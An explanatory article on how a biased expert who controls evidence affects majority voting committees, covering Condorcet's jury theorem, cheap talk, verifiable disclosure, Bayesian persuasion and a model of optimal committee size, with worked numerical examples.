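# Committee votes on releases when a biased, informed expert presents the evidence

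## The decision, the members and the expert

Economists and political theorists study committees as a way of pooling knowledge. Each member knows a little about a question, and their vote decides the group's answer. Some of this work deals with committees that get part of their evidence from someone who wants a particular answer. In the basic case, a committee must either release something or hold it back. Before the vote, a well-informed expert presents evidence. The expert has no vote and wants release more often than the members do. Examples of such experts are a drug company that presents its trial results to a panel of physicians and a product team at an AI developer that presents test results to the colleagues who must approve a launch.

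Ghosh, Postl and Roy (2017) model this case in *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion* using a scale from 0 to 1, which can be read as the product's true harmfulness. If the members knew the product's position on the scale, they would all want to release it below some cut-off and hold it above. The expert wants release at every position. The members do not know the position, but before seeing any evidence they all share the same prior chance, F, that it lies below the cut-off and release is the right decision. F is also how often the expert and fully informed members would want the same thing. If F is 0.9, they would disagree on one product in ten, and if F is 0.3, on seven in ten.

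Each member also has a private signal, which is imperfect evidence about whether release is right. For example, a toxicologist may remember a similar compound that failed, or an engineer may have spent an afternoon using the model. The signal is correct with probability p, called its precision, which is between one half and one. The committee has an odd number of members, who all vote at the same time, and the majority decides.

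The members in this model would all agree if they knew the facts. In real committees, members' interests can conflict. Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, give the example of a board voting on a merger, where managers fear losing their posts to the new team and investors want a larger company. The model leaves out such conflicts so that any bad decision must result from how information reaches the members or how they vote on it.

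### Two errors and the release bar

A committee can make two kinds of error. It makes a false release when it releases something that fully informed members would have refused, and a false hold when it refuses something they would have released. Members who do not know the truth have to weigh the two risks, which requires estimating how likely each error is.

Members use Bayes' rule to update the probability that release is right after seeing their signals. Suppose that probability starts at F = 0.4 and each signal is correct with probability p = 0.7. Of 100 such products, 40 should be released, and a member would see a favourable signal for 28 of them (70%). The other 60 should not be released, but the member would still see a favourable signal for 18 of them (30%). Release is therefore right for 28 of the 46 products with favourable signals, so a favourable signal raises the probability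 from 40% to about 61%. An unfavourable signal lowers it to 12/54, or about 22%.

Whether 61% is enough depends on what the errors cost. Li and Suen write the comparison as an inequality. If q is the probability that release is right, releasing carries an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false release, and holding carries an expected cost of q times the cost of a false hold. Release is the cheaper choice once q exceeds

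release bar = cost of false release / (cost of false release + cost of false hold).

If a false release and a false hold are equally bad, a member votes for release when the probability that release is correct exceeds 1/2, so a member who puts it at 61% votes for release. If a false release is three times as bad as a false hold, the threshold rises to 3/4 and the same member votes to hold. Two members who read the evidence identically can therefore vote differently if they weigh the errors differently.

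A high bar can also make a signal useless. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, describe a juror who initially thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and regards convicting an innocent person as twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The juror's bar for conviction is then a 2/3 probability of guilt. If the signal is right only 60% of the time, a signal of guilt raises the probability to only 60%, so the juror should acquit whatever the signal.

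### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classical argument for committees goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that every member votes as his or her own signal suggests, which the literature calls informative voting. Suppose too that the signals are independent: once we fix whether release is right, one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of n members then reaches the right decision with probability

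J_n(p) = the sum, over j from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n,j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j),

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly j members have correct signals, and the sum runs over every j that makes a majority. With three members and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, which together give 0.784. The table shows the same calculation for other committees.

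| Members | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.500 | 0.648 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 0.126 | 0.500 | 0.710 | 0.874 |

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the general result that, if p is above one half, J_n(p) rises with every pair of members added and approaches 1 as the committee grows. It can approach 1 quickly. In an example from Squintani's lecture notes, *Political Economy*, a committee of 13 members with p = 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time.

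Squintani's proof adds members two at a time, which shows why a larger committee is more accurate. Two newcomers can overturn the decision of a three-member committee only if it split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. If each member is right with probability p = 0.7, the three choose the right answer by two to one with probability 0.441, and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.09, so they overturn a right decision with probability 0.040. The three choose the wrong answer by two to one with probability 0.189, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.49, so they correct a wrong decision with probability 0.093. The difference, 0.053, is the increase in the committee's probability of being right, from 0.784 with three members to 0.837 with five.

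If p is below one half, added members spoil more decisions than they correct, and the committee's chance of being right falls with size, from 0.3 with one member to 0.126 with seven. A member who knew that p was 0.3 could vote against the signal, so the danger arises when members do not know that p is low. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes how this can happen. People may be right on most of the questions they face and yet usually wrong on a particular kind, such as cases where a witness seems honest but is lying.

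### Voting as if one's own vote decides

Condorcet assumed that people who want the right answer will vote as their own signals suggest, which is called informative voting. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) showed that this may not be rational, even when all members want the same thing. Informative voting may not be a Nash equilibrium, in which no member could do better by changing only their own vote.

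A member's vote changes the outcome only if the others split evenly, in which case the member is pivotal. A rational member therefore considers what would be true if the others had split evenly, and votes based on that and his or her private signal.

Members who suppose that their vote is pivotal should sometimes vote against their own signal. Suppose favourable signals are scarce, so that a product that deserves release produces one with probability 0.6, and a product that does not with probability only 0.1. Take F = 0.5, three members, and both kinds of error equally bad. A member with an unfavourable signal, deciding alone, would put the chance that release is right at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), about 31%, and would hold. As one of three, the member is pivotal only if the other two hold one favourable and one unfavourable signal, which makes one favourable and two unfavourable signals in total.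 A product that deserves release produces that particular pattern with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, and one that does not with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The chance that release is right is then about 54%, so the member should vote for release despite the unfavourable signal.

Laslier and Weibull, who generalise the 1996 result, prove that even a slight difference in precision between the two kinds of signal makes informative voting irrational under majority rule once the committee is large enough. If signals are right 72% of the time about products that should stay back and 70% of the time about products that deserve release, with F and the costs as before, their condition for informative voting to be rational first fails at 45 members. A small difference therefore leaves informative voting rational on a panel of ordinary size, but a large one can make it irrational with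 only three members.

When both kinds of signal are equally precise, an even split among the others carries no information under majority rule, because the favourable and unfavourable signals cancel. The member then has only F and the private signal to go on. If there is no expert and the two errors are equally bad, informative voting is rational when F lies between 1 − p and p, as Ghosh and colleagues state for their model. For p = 0.7, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. Above 0.7, release is more likely right than wrong even after an unfavourable signal, so everyone votes for release, and below 0.3 everyone votes to hold. If a false release is three times as bad as a false hold, the range shifts to about 0.56 to 0.88.

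Outside the range, the committee discards information. Suppose three members have p = 0.7, equal costs and F = 0.2. All vote to hold, and they are right 80% of the time. If all three had favourable signals, they would still hold, although the chance that release was right would be 76%. A rule requiring all three votes for release would let them vote by their signals and be right about 85% of the time. More generally, Austen-Smith and Banks proved, and Laslier and Weibull restate, that among members with the same beliefs and costs, informative voting is an equilibrium under a given vote threshold exactly when that threshold is the best one for the committee. Members who ignore their signals may therefore be reasoning correctly under a badly chosen rule.

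It is less certain how much of this carries over to real voters, because small changes to the model change the conclusions. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reverse the 1996 finding for large electorates by adding voters who receive no information. Laslier and Weibull find that even a slight dislike of voting against one's own belief restores informative voting in large committees. The model also has many equilibria. For example, everyone always voting for release is an equilibrium, because no single vote can change the outcome. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that members settle on the equilibrium most likely to produce a correct decision, among those in which all members follow the same plan and nobody votes at random. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*, describe another pattern, in which three members vote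 by their signals and the rest split into two equal groups that always cast opposing votes. With p = 0.7, such a committee is right 78.4% of the time, regardless of its size.

An expert's evidence affects the vote by changing the members' shared starting probability that release is right. Suppose five members with p = 0.7 and equal costs start at F = 0.5. They vote by their signals, and the committee is right 83.7% of the time. Now suppose they all first read the same report, which is right 72% of the time and favours release. Their shared probability rises to 0.72, just outside the range in which they vote by their signals. Even a member with an unfavourable signal now thinks release is right with probability 52%, so all five vote for it. The committee is then right 72% of the time, the same as the report alone.

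They could avoid the loss if one member always followed the report and the other four voted by their signals. The committee would then be right about 84% of the time, and no member would gain by switching. People sometimes find such arrangements. Heese and Lauermann mention a 1996 voting experiment by Ladha, Miller and Oppenheimer in which participants took different roles and did better than any equilibrium with identical plans allows. But the five members must agree on which of them will ignore his or her own signal.

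The report in this example was honest, and nobody with a stake in the decision had picked it. Even so, Condorcet's theorem assumes that the members' information is independent, and a presentation they all hear gives them a common source of error. Secret ballots do not help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out, votes that never influence one another can still all be wrong when they rest on shared evidence. The theorem also treats p as a fixed fact about the members, which presumes that nobody selects what they see. An expert who decides which trial to present or which test to run does select what they see, and in Ghosh and colleagues' model the effect is strong enough that no committee gains from having more than five members.

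## What a biased expert can do with evidence

The five members in the last example read an honest report, but an expert who wants release will choose what goes into the report. The effect of that choice depends on whether the expert can invent evidence, hide it or only decide which tests to run. The simplest case is a single decision-maker with no private signal. Suppose the prior chance F that release is right is 0.3 and the two errors are equally bad, so the release bar is 0.5. Without evidence, the decision-maker holds all of 100 such products, and 30 of those are false holds.

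### Claims that nobody can check

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that the speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. Sobel and Crawford (1982) gave the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The expert knows where the truth lies on a scale and sends a message, and the decision-maker then chooses an action. They showed that, in equilibrium, the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

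For example, suppose a decision-maker must set the size of a first production run. The ideal size is equally likely to be anything up to 1 million units, and only the expert knows it. The expert wants 100,000 units more than the ideal, and both dislike being further from the size they want. The expert cannot credibly report an exact figure, because they would add 100,000 to it, but they can credibly say whether the ideal is above or below 300,000. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported interval, either 150,000 or 650,000. If the ideal is exactly 300,000, the expert wants 400,000, and both choices miss that by 250,000. The expert therefore prefers the larger run when the ideal is above 300,000 and the smaller run when it is below, so they have no reason to lie. If the expert wanted only 50,000 extra units, three intervals would be possible. If they wanted 250,000 or more,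 no message would carry any information.

When the only choice is between release and hold, and the expert always wants release, talk cannot affect the decision. Suppose the decision-maker released more often after hearing "safe" than after hearing "doubtful". The expert would then call every product safe, so the word would carry no information. The decision-maker is left with F and holds all 100 products. This hurts the expert too, because the decision-maker cannot identify the 30 products that deserve release.

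Talk becomes useful again if the expert and the decision-maker agree about some of the bad products. Suppose the expert would also want to hold back 45 of the 70 products that do not deserve release. The expert could then credibly warn about those 45. Of the 55 products without a warning, 30 deserve release, or about 55%, which is enough for the decision-maker to release them.

### Evidence the expert can withhold but not fake

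Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, an approach that Grossman and Milgrom began in separate papers in 1981. Under verifiable disclosure, the expert can withhold evidence but cannot lie. For example, a company might leave a trial out of its submission but could not change the trial's results.

Grossman and Milgrom argued that a biased expert may end up showing all the evidence, including the bad news. To see why, suppose a medical device has a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and its maker can prove the grade. A regulator allows the device in ten hospitals for each point of the grade it expects, and the maker wants as many hospitals as possible.

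1. If all makers stayed silent, the regulator would expect a grade of 3 and allow 30 hospitals. Makers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by proving it.
2. Silence would then come only from grades 1 to 3. The regulator would expect a 2 and allow 20 hospitals, so makers with a 3 would prove it.
3. Silence would then mean a 1 or a 2, which is worth 15 hospitals, so makers with a 2 would prove it.
4. Only makers with a 1 would have nothing to gain from disclosure, and the regulator would know that silence means a 1.

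Economists call this unravelling. The regulator learns every grade without requiring disclosure. But the argument depends on the regulator knowing that the maker has a test result.

Dye relaxed that assumption in 1985. Suppose half of 100 devices have no test results, and the regulator cannot tell which. The 50 untested devices have an average grade of 3. Another 20 have proven grades of 1 or 2, averaging 1.5. If the makers of all 70 stay silent, the regulator expects a grade of about 2.6 and allows each device in 26 hospitals. A maker with a 2 stays silent because disclosure would bring only 20 hospitals, while a maker with a 3 discloses and gets 30. Unravelling therefore stops at grade 3. The makers of untested devices lose about four hospitals each because the regulator cannot distinguish them from makers who are hiding bad results.

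The same thing can happen when the choice is between release and hold. Suppose 60 of 100 products deserve release and the expert has conclusive evidence about one product in five. The expert shows the 12 favourable results and hides the 8 unfavourable ones. Of the 88 products shown without evidence, 48 deserve release, or 55%, so the decision-maker releases them all, including the 8 the expert knows to be bad. If the expert had evidence about half of the products, silence would be a stronger sign that a product was bad. Only 30 of the 70 products shown without evidence would deserve release, so the decision-maker would hold them.

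Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) point out in *Withholding Verifiable Information* that unravelling also depends on the decision-maker responding to every small improvement in the evidence. A decision-maker who can only release or hold cannot respond this way. Suppose a product's harmfulness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and release is right below 0.3, so F is again 0.3. The expert always has proof but shows only that harmfulness is below 0.6, when that is true. Half of the products below 0.6 deserve release, which just reaches the bar, so the decision-maker releases 60 products out of 100 and is wrong about 30 of them. (Economists usually assume that the decision-maker releases in a tie. If not, the expert could show that harmfulness is below 0.59.) An expert with a product at 0.1 could prove much more but would gain nothing, and an expert with a product at 0.7 cannot truthfully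 claim that it is below 0.6.

The decision-maker can do better by assuming the worst about any vague claim. Experts with good products then have to prove that harmfulness is below 0.3, and all the errors disappear. Both patterns are equilibria. In the situations that Shishkin and colleagues study, the expert's equilibrium payoff can be anything from the full-disclosure payoff to the highest possible payoff.

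### A test designed to persuade

In Bayesian persuasion, the expert's power comes instead from choosing which test to run before knowing whether release is right. The decision-maker sees which test was chosen, and the expert must report the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and a judge who initially puts the chance of guilt at 0.3. The same numbers apply to a product with F = 0.3 and a release bar of 0.5.

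A perfect test would lead to release 30% of the time. The expert can get more releases with a test that passes every product that deserves release and 3/7 of the others. Of 100 products, all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones pass. A product that passes therefore deserves release with probability 0.5, and the decision-maker releases all 60, half of them falsely. The decision-maker knows how the test works and that the expert chose it to get more releases, but has no better option than to release after a pass.

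Bayes' rule sets the limit on what the expert can achieve, because the decision-maker's probability after the test must on average equal F. Here it is 0 for the 40 products that fail and 0.5 for the 60 that pass, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The expert gets the most releases when the failures are certain to be bad and the passes only just reach the bar. If good products sometimes failed, the expert could gain by passing them. If the probability after a pass were above the bar, the expert could pass a few more bad products. When F is below the bar, the highest possible chance of release is therefore

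chance of release = F / release bar,

and a fraction of those releases equal to one minus the bar is false.

If a false hold and a false release are equally bad, the decision-maker gains nothing from this test, because it removes the 30 false holds that would occur without evidence but adds 30 false releases.

A decision-maker with a higher bar gets a more informative test. If the bar is 0.75, the expert can get only 40 releases, so the test passes 10 of the 70 bad products instead of 30. If the bar is 0.3 or lower, the decision-maker would release without evidence, and the expert has no reason to run a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can therefore reduce the information the expert provides. With cheap talk, closer preferences usually lead the expert to provide more information.

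### Stopping when the evidence is good enough

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, showed that an expert can get a similar result without designing a special test. In their model, the expert pays for research that produces a steady stream of results that everyone sees. The results tend upwards for products that deserve release and downwards for the others, but they are noisy. The expert can ask for approval only once, and stops research to ask as soon as the probability that release is right reaches the bar. If the probability falls far enough, the expert gives up because further research is no longer worth its cost.

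If research is free and delay does not matter, the expert gives up only when the product is almost certainly bad. The probability that the product is good then starts at 0.3 and ends at either 0.5 or 0. Because it must still average 0.3, it reaches 0.5 in 60% of cases, as with the designed test. If research is costly, the expert might give up at 0.1. The probability would then reach 0.5 in half of the cases, so out of 100 products, 50 would be released, 25 of them falsely. The expert would abandon the other 50, including 5 good ones. The published results are complete and accurate, and the bias comes only from the expert's choice of when to stop.

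A decision-maker who can ask for more research will hold out for stronger evidence than the bar requires. Approval then takes more research, so the expert gives up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the decision-maker commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard, because the expert will then research for longer. When research is free and delay does not matter, the decision-maker can remove all errors by making a commitment. In the example, committing to release only at 0.75 would already cut the errors from 30 to 10.

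Henry and Ottaviani conclude that letting the expert decide when to stop can be best for society when research is expensive enough. Stricter regimes cause experts to abandon more good products, and a strict decision-maker ignores the expert's benefit from approval. But their measure of social benefit includes the expert's profit and research costs, and the power to demand more research never makes the decision-maker worse off. They compare the three regimes to stages in the history of American drug regulation. In the early twentieth century, doctors and patients had to judge drugs on whatever evidence companies offered. A 1938 law began to give the Food and Drug Administration power to ask for more, and amendments in 1962 allowed it to set standards before research began.

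Setting a standard in advance is harder if the decision-maker does not know which tests the expert can run. In *Screening for Choice Sets*, Gan and Li (2026) study experts who can hide tests they could run. If the decision-maker knew which tests were available, the best rule would punish any concealment with the worst outcome the decision-maker could impose on the expert without the expert's help. If the decision-maker does not know, the best rule may give experts no extra reward for revealing better tests over part of the range.

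### Does the expert have to be bound?

Bayesian persuasion assumes that experts report what they find, which real experts are rarely bound to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that some are. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and companies must submit the designs of drug trials to the regulator in advance. They also show that the outcome is the same if the expert can hide the result but not fake it, provided the decision-maker knows which test the expert ran. The decision-maker will then treat a missing result as a bad one. Henry and Ottaviani's model also allows the expert to keep results private, provided the decision-maker can see how long the research lasted.

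The harder case is an expert who knows the truth before deciding what to show. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows how the 60% result can fail in this case. Under the designed test, a bad product passes with probability 3/7. An expert who knew that the product was bad and could choose the message would always send the favourable one, so the decision-maker would stop trusting it. If the expert can only prove that a good product is good or that a bad product is bad, only good products are released, and the decision-maker makes no errors.

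But the collapse happens because the example has only two kinds of product. Titova and Zhang prove that an unbound expert can match a bound one if and only if one of the bound expert's best plans meets two conditions. The plan must give each product a definite decision instead of leaving it to chance, and it must never leave the expert worse off than revealing the truth would. The earlier claim that harmfulness is below 0.6 meets both conditions. More generally, when the choice is between release and hold and products vary continuously, such a plan always exists. The outcomes for the running example are as follows.

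| What the expert can do | Releases per 100 | False releases | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims that nobody can check | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Prove only that a product is good or bad | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Prove that harmfulness is below 0.6, and show no more | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Design a test and be bound to report it | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Research in public and give up at 0.1 | 50 | 25 | 5 |

In every row except the second, the decision-maker makes 30 errors, the same number as with no expert. Titova and Zhang's results also show that when the expert always has proof and products vary continuously, every product that deserves release gets it, apart from borderline cases, because its expert could always reveal the truth. False releases can range from 0 to 30, depending on how sceptical the decision-maker is.

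With three options, being bound can matter even when products vary continuously. In an example from Shishkin and colleagues, a buyer can refuse a product, buy it alone or buy it with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants the add-on only if expected quality is at least 0.75. If the seller earns half as much from the product alone as from the bundle, an unbound seller does as well as a bound one. If the seller earns 60% as much, a bound seller does best by selling some products with quality of up to 0.83 without the add-on. An unbound seller with a product of quality near 0.83 would prove its quality and sell the bundle instead, and so cannot carry out this plan.

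In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) consider an expert who does not know the truth, runs tests in secret and shows only selected results. The decision-maker does not know how many tests the expert was able to run. In one of their examples, F is 0.5 and the bar is 0.75, so a bound expert would get release two-thirds of the time by using a test that passes every good product and a third of bad ones. Suppose an unbound expert can always run one test and, after each test, has a 50% chance of being able to run another. This expert can choose a stricter test that passes every good product but only a fifth of bad ones, repeat it as often as possible and show a single pass if there is one. A third of bad products then pass at least once. The decision-maker allows for this and still releases after seeing a pass, so the unbound expert does as well as a bound one.

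This result requires the expert always to have at least one test to show. If some products have no test, the committee must still hold a product when the expert stays silent, or an expert with bad results would stay silent too. Good products with no test would then be held. In the running example with F = 0.3, if one product in ten had no test, 3 of the 30 good products would be held, and the expert could get at most 54 releases instead of 60.

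Arieli and Stewart's result also concerns the equilibrium that is best for the expert, and others may be worse. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives conditions under which an expert does as well as a bound one in every equilibrium. The expert can do worse only if being bound would bring more than full disclosure and the decision-maker is uncertain how many further tests the expert can run. In the running example, being bound brings 60 releases and full disclosure brings 30. The expert is therefore sure of 60 if the decision-maker knows how many further tests the expert can run, but may get fewer otherwise. The expert can never get more than 60, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives an expert more than being bound does.

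## How committee size changes what the expert shows

The decision-maker in the last section knew only the prior chance F and what the expert chose to show. Committee members usually know a little more from private signals, which the expert has to take into account. Ghosh and colleagues work out what the expert shows such members and how this depends on the size of the committee. They released the analysis as a University of Bath working paper in July 2017, and the index EconPapers lists no journal version. The text contradicts the paper's own propositions in two places, and the propositions are more reliable there.

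In the model, the expert first divides the scale of harmfulness into ranges and must then announce which range contains the true value. The members vote without discussion, based on the announcement and their private signals. The two errors are equally bad, and a member who is exactly undecided votes for release.

### A report that outweighs private signals

Suppose F is 0.45 and p is 0.7. Of 1,400 products, 630 are good, meaning they deserve release, and 770 are bad. Without the expert, members would vote according to their signals. The expert would prefer a favourable report that persuades everyone to vote for release, including members with unfavourable signals. That report should cover all 630 good products and as many bad ones as the members will tolerate.

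The report can cover at most 270 bad products. It then covers 900 products, of which 70% are good. Each member sees an unfavourable signal for 30% of the 630 good products, which is 189, and for 70% of the 270 bad products, which is also 189. A member with an unfavourable signal therefore thinks release is as likely to be right as wrong, and is just willing to vote for it. If the report covered any more bad products, this member would vote to hold.

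The same reasoning gives the general rule. If a share q of the products in the report are good, a member with an unfavourable signal compares q(1 − p) with (1 − q)p, and the two are equal when q = p. The report can therefore cover a share F/p of all products. The expert announces that every other product is in the harmful range, and members hold those. The only errors are the bad products inside the favourable report, so

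chance of a right decision = 1 − F(1 − p)/p.

With F = 0.45 and p = 0.7, this is 80.7%. If harmfulness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, members want release when it is below 0.45, and the expert tells them only whether it is below about 0.64.

The number of members does not appear in the formula. Both kinds of signal are equally precise, so a member learns nothing from being pivotal and needs the same report to be persuaded as a member deciding alone. Once the report has persuaded the members with unfavourable signals, everyone votes the same way and extra signals don't change the outcome.

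Without the expert, accuracy would rise with committee size, as Condorcet's theorem implies, from 70% for one member to 78.4% for three and 83.7% for five. The expert therefore helps committees of one or three and harms committees of five or more.

Private signals still protect the committee, even though no vote depends on them, because the expert has to reveal more to better-informed members. If members had no signals, the favourable report would only have to reach the release bar of 0.5, and the expert could get 1,260 of the 1,400 products released, 630 of them falsely. The signals cut the false releases to 270. If the signals were right 90% of the time, the favourable report could include only 70 bad products.

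### Why three members can get a different report from one

This plan, the wide report, is not always the best one for the expert. Suppose F is 0.2 and p is 0.9. Of 900 such products, 180 are good. The wide report would cover these and 20 bad ones, so the expert would get 200 releases.

Against a single member, the expert can do better by clearing only some of the good products. Suppose the expert places 100 good products in the safest range and the other 800 products in one doubtful range, where 80 (10%) are good. A favourable signal raises the chance that a doubtful product is good from 10% to exactly 50%, so the member votes by the signal. The member releases the 100 cleared products, 72 of the other 80 good ones and 72 of the 720 bad ones. The expert gets 244 releases instead of 200. The member makes 80 errors in 900 decisions, an accuracy of 91.1%.

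This plan, partial clearance, relies on the member's mistakes. A majority of three makes fewer, erring only 2.8% of the time when each member is wrong 10% of the time. Partial clearance would then get about 198 products released, made up of the 100 cleared products, about 78 other good ones and about 20 bad ones. The wide report still gets 200 released, so the expert switches to it. The committee now makes only 20 errors and is right 97.8% of the time.

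Most of that improvement comes from having three members vote. If the expert had kept to partial clearance, three members would have been right 97.5% of the time, so the switch to the wide report adds only 0.3 percentage points. The switch also ends the benefit of adding members. Five members would have been right 99.2% of the time under partial clearance, but under the wide report they are right 97.8% of the time, the same as three members.

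When F lies between 1 − p and one half, the expert prefers the wide report if

F/(1 − F) > (1 − J_n(p)) × (2p − 1)/(1 − p),

where J_n(p) is again the chance that a majority of n members has correct signals. In the example, the left side is 0.25. The right side is 0.8 for one member and 0.224 for three. It falls as the committee grows, because larger majorities make fewer mistakes for the expert to exploit.

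### No gain beyond five members

Without an expert, members would all vote to hold if F is below 1 − p. Partial clearance does not work in this case because clearing good products would make the rest look even worse. The expert can instead identify some of the bad products and let them be held. Suppose p is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so 100 of 1,000 products are good. The expert announces that 500 bad products are in the most harmful range. Of the remaining 500, 20% are good, which is just enough for members to vote by their signals.

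A single member then releases 160 products, 80 good and 80 bad. This is more than the 125 releases the wide report would lead to, but the member is right only 90% of the time, the same as without an expert. Three members release about 131 products, still more than 125, and are right 94.8% of the time. Five members would release only about 117, so the expert uses the wide report instead, and the committee is right 97.5% of the time. The table gives the chance of a right decision in all three examples, with and without the expert.

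| Members | F = 0.45, p = 0.7: with | without | F = 0.2, p = 0.9: with | without | F = 0.1, p = 0.8: with | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 70.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 80.7% | 78.4% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 83.7% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| 7 | 80.7% | 87.4% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% |

Ghosh and colleagues prove that with five or more members, the expert always prefers the wide report, unless F is so high that the expert doesn't need to show anything. Five members voting by majority are wrong too rarely for the expert to gain by letting them use their signals. Since accuracy under the wide report does not depend on committee size, no committee gains from having more than five members. The smallest committee that reaches the highest possible accuracy is as follows.

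| Prior chance F | Further condition | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | none | 1 |
| Between 1 − p and 1/2 | F at least (2p − 1)/(2p) | 1 |
| Between 1 − p and 1/2 | F below that, but at least (1 − p)(2p − 1)(2p + 1)/[p(4p(1 − p) + 1)] | 3 |
| Between 1 − p and 1/2 | F below both | 5 |
| Below 1 − p | p below 0.707 | 1 |
| Below 1 − p | p between 0.707 and 0.761 | 3 |
| Below 1 − p | p above 0.761 | 5 |

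As members become better informed, the committee size needed can rise and then fall. With F at 0.2, one member is enough until p reaches about 0.71, three are enough until 0.76, and five are needed until about 0.88. Above that, three are enough again, because a majority of three is then accurate enough to make the expert choose the wide report. *Size of committees under outside influence* (Ghosh, Postl and Roy, 2015), an earlier version of the 2017 paper, concluded that the number of members needed rises with precision when F is below one half. The 2017 paper shows that this holds only if F is also above about 0.24.

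### When members do better without the expert

A committee could also refuse to hear the expert. If members would otherwise vote by their signals and the expert uses the wide report, the expert helps when the error rate with the expert, F(1 − p)/p, is lower than the error rate without, 1 − J_n(p). With p = 0.7, the expert helps a committee of one when F is below 0.7, a committee of three when F is below about 0.50, five below 0.38 and seven below 0.29. The limit falls because larger committees are more accurate when members vote by their signals, so they lose more accuracy when members stop using them.

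When F is above one half, the result depends on whether F exceeds p. If it does, members would vote for release even after unfavourable signals, so the expert reveals nothing and the committee always votes for release. With F = 0.8 and p = 0.7, a committee of any size is right 80% of the time, with or without the expert.

If F is above one half but below p, the expert uses the wide report against a committee of any size. With F = 0.6 and p = 0.7, the committee is right 74.3% of the time. Without the expert, one member would do worse than this, but three would do better, at 78.4%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in this range, seven or more members always do better without the expert. A single member always does better with the expert, but committees of three or five rarely do. Three members can benefit only if F is below about 0.53, and five only if it is below about 0.501.

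The paper's introduction says that the expert always harms a committee of seven or more, but the proof covers only the cases in which F is between one half and p. Outside that range, the expert can help. For example, a committee of seven with F = 0.42 and p = 0.6 is right 71% of the time without the expert and 72% with the expert. When F is below 1 − p, the expert never harms the committee. The appendix says at one point that the expert "always harms" it in this case, but the appendix's formulas give the opposite result, as the example with F = 0.1 shows.

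These comparisons weight all errors equally, although some false releases may do much more damage than others. In the example with 1,400 products, the wide report contains the 270 least harmful of the bad products. If harmfulness is spread evenly over the scale, 500 products are more harmful than any in the report, and the committee holds back all of them. Five members voting without the expert would make fewer errors overall but release about 82 of those 500. A committee that worries most about the worst products could therefore prefer to hear the expert even when doing so increases the total number of errors.

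Letting the expert decide is never better than keeping the committee. The expert would release everything and be right only with probability F, which is 45% in the first example.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that very large companies should let all shareholders vote and exclude expert recommendations, and that smaller ones should form small committees and invite experts. They cite mixed evidence on group size. Yermack found in 1996 that large American companies with larger boards were worth less. A 2000 survey of American hospital ethics committees found that people on larger committees thought their committees were more successful. Neither finding tests the model, since a biased expert is only one of many things that could make large groups do better or worse.

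### How the results depend on the assumptions

Members in the model all follow the same voting plan, but they would do better if they could divide up roles. Suppose three members with p = 0.7 agree that one of them will always vote for release after a favourable report, while the other two vote by their signals. The committee then releases the product unless both of those signals are unfavourable. To be certain of release, the expert needs a report favourable enough that the product still has a one-half probability of being good after two unfavourable signals. This requires about 84% of the products given that report to be good. With F = 0.45, making release certain after a favourable report is still the expert's best plan, and the committee is right 91.7% of the time instead of 80.7%.

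Adding members does not necessarily increase this gain. If five members chose their roles equally well, a report would have to be about 93% good to guarantee release. The expert would do better with partial clearance, and the committee would be right about 87% of the time.

Dividing up roles would also improve decisions without the expert, so the model's estimate of how much the expert helps can be too high. In the example with F = 0.1 and p = 0.8, without an expert, all members vote to hold and are right 90% of the time. If one of five members always voted to hold and the other four voted by their signals, the committee would be right 95.7% of the time.

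Liu (2019), in *Voting with public information*, finds that following the expert is almost always an equilibrium, even though it wastes information, and that members may be able to use more of what they know if they can coordinate on a more complicated plan. An early version of *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* describes an equilibrium that does better than always following the expert, in which members whose signals disagree with the expert choose at random whether to follow the expert or their own signal.

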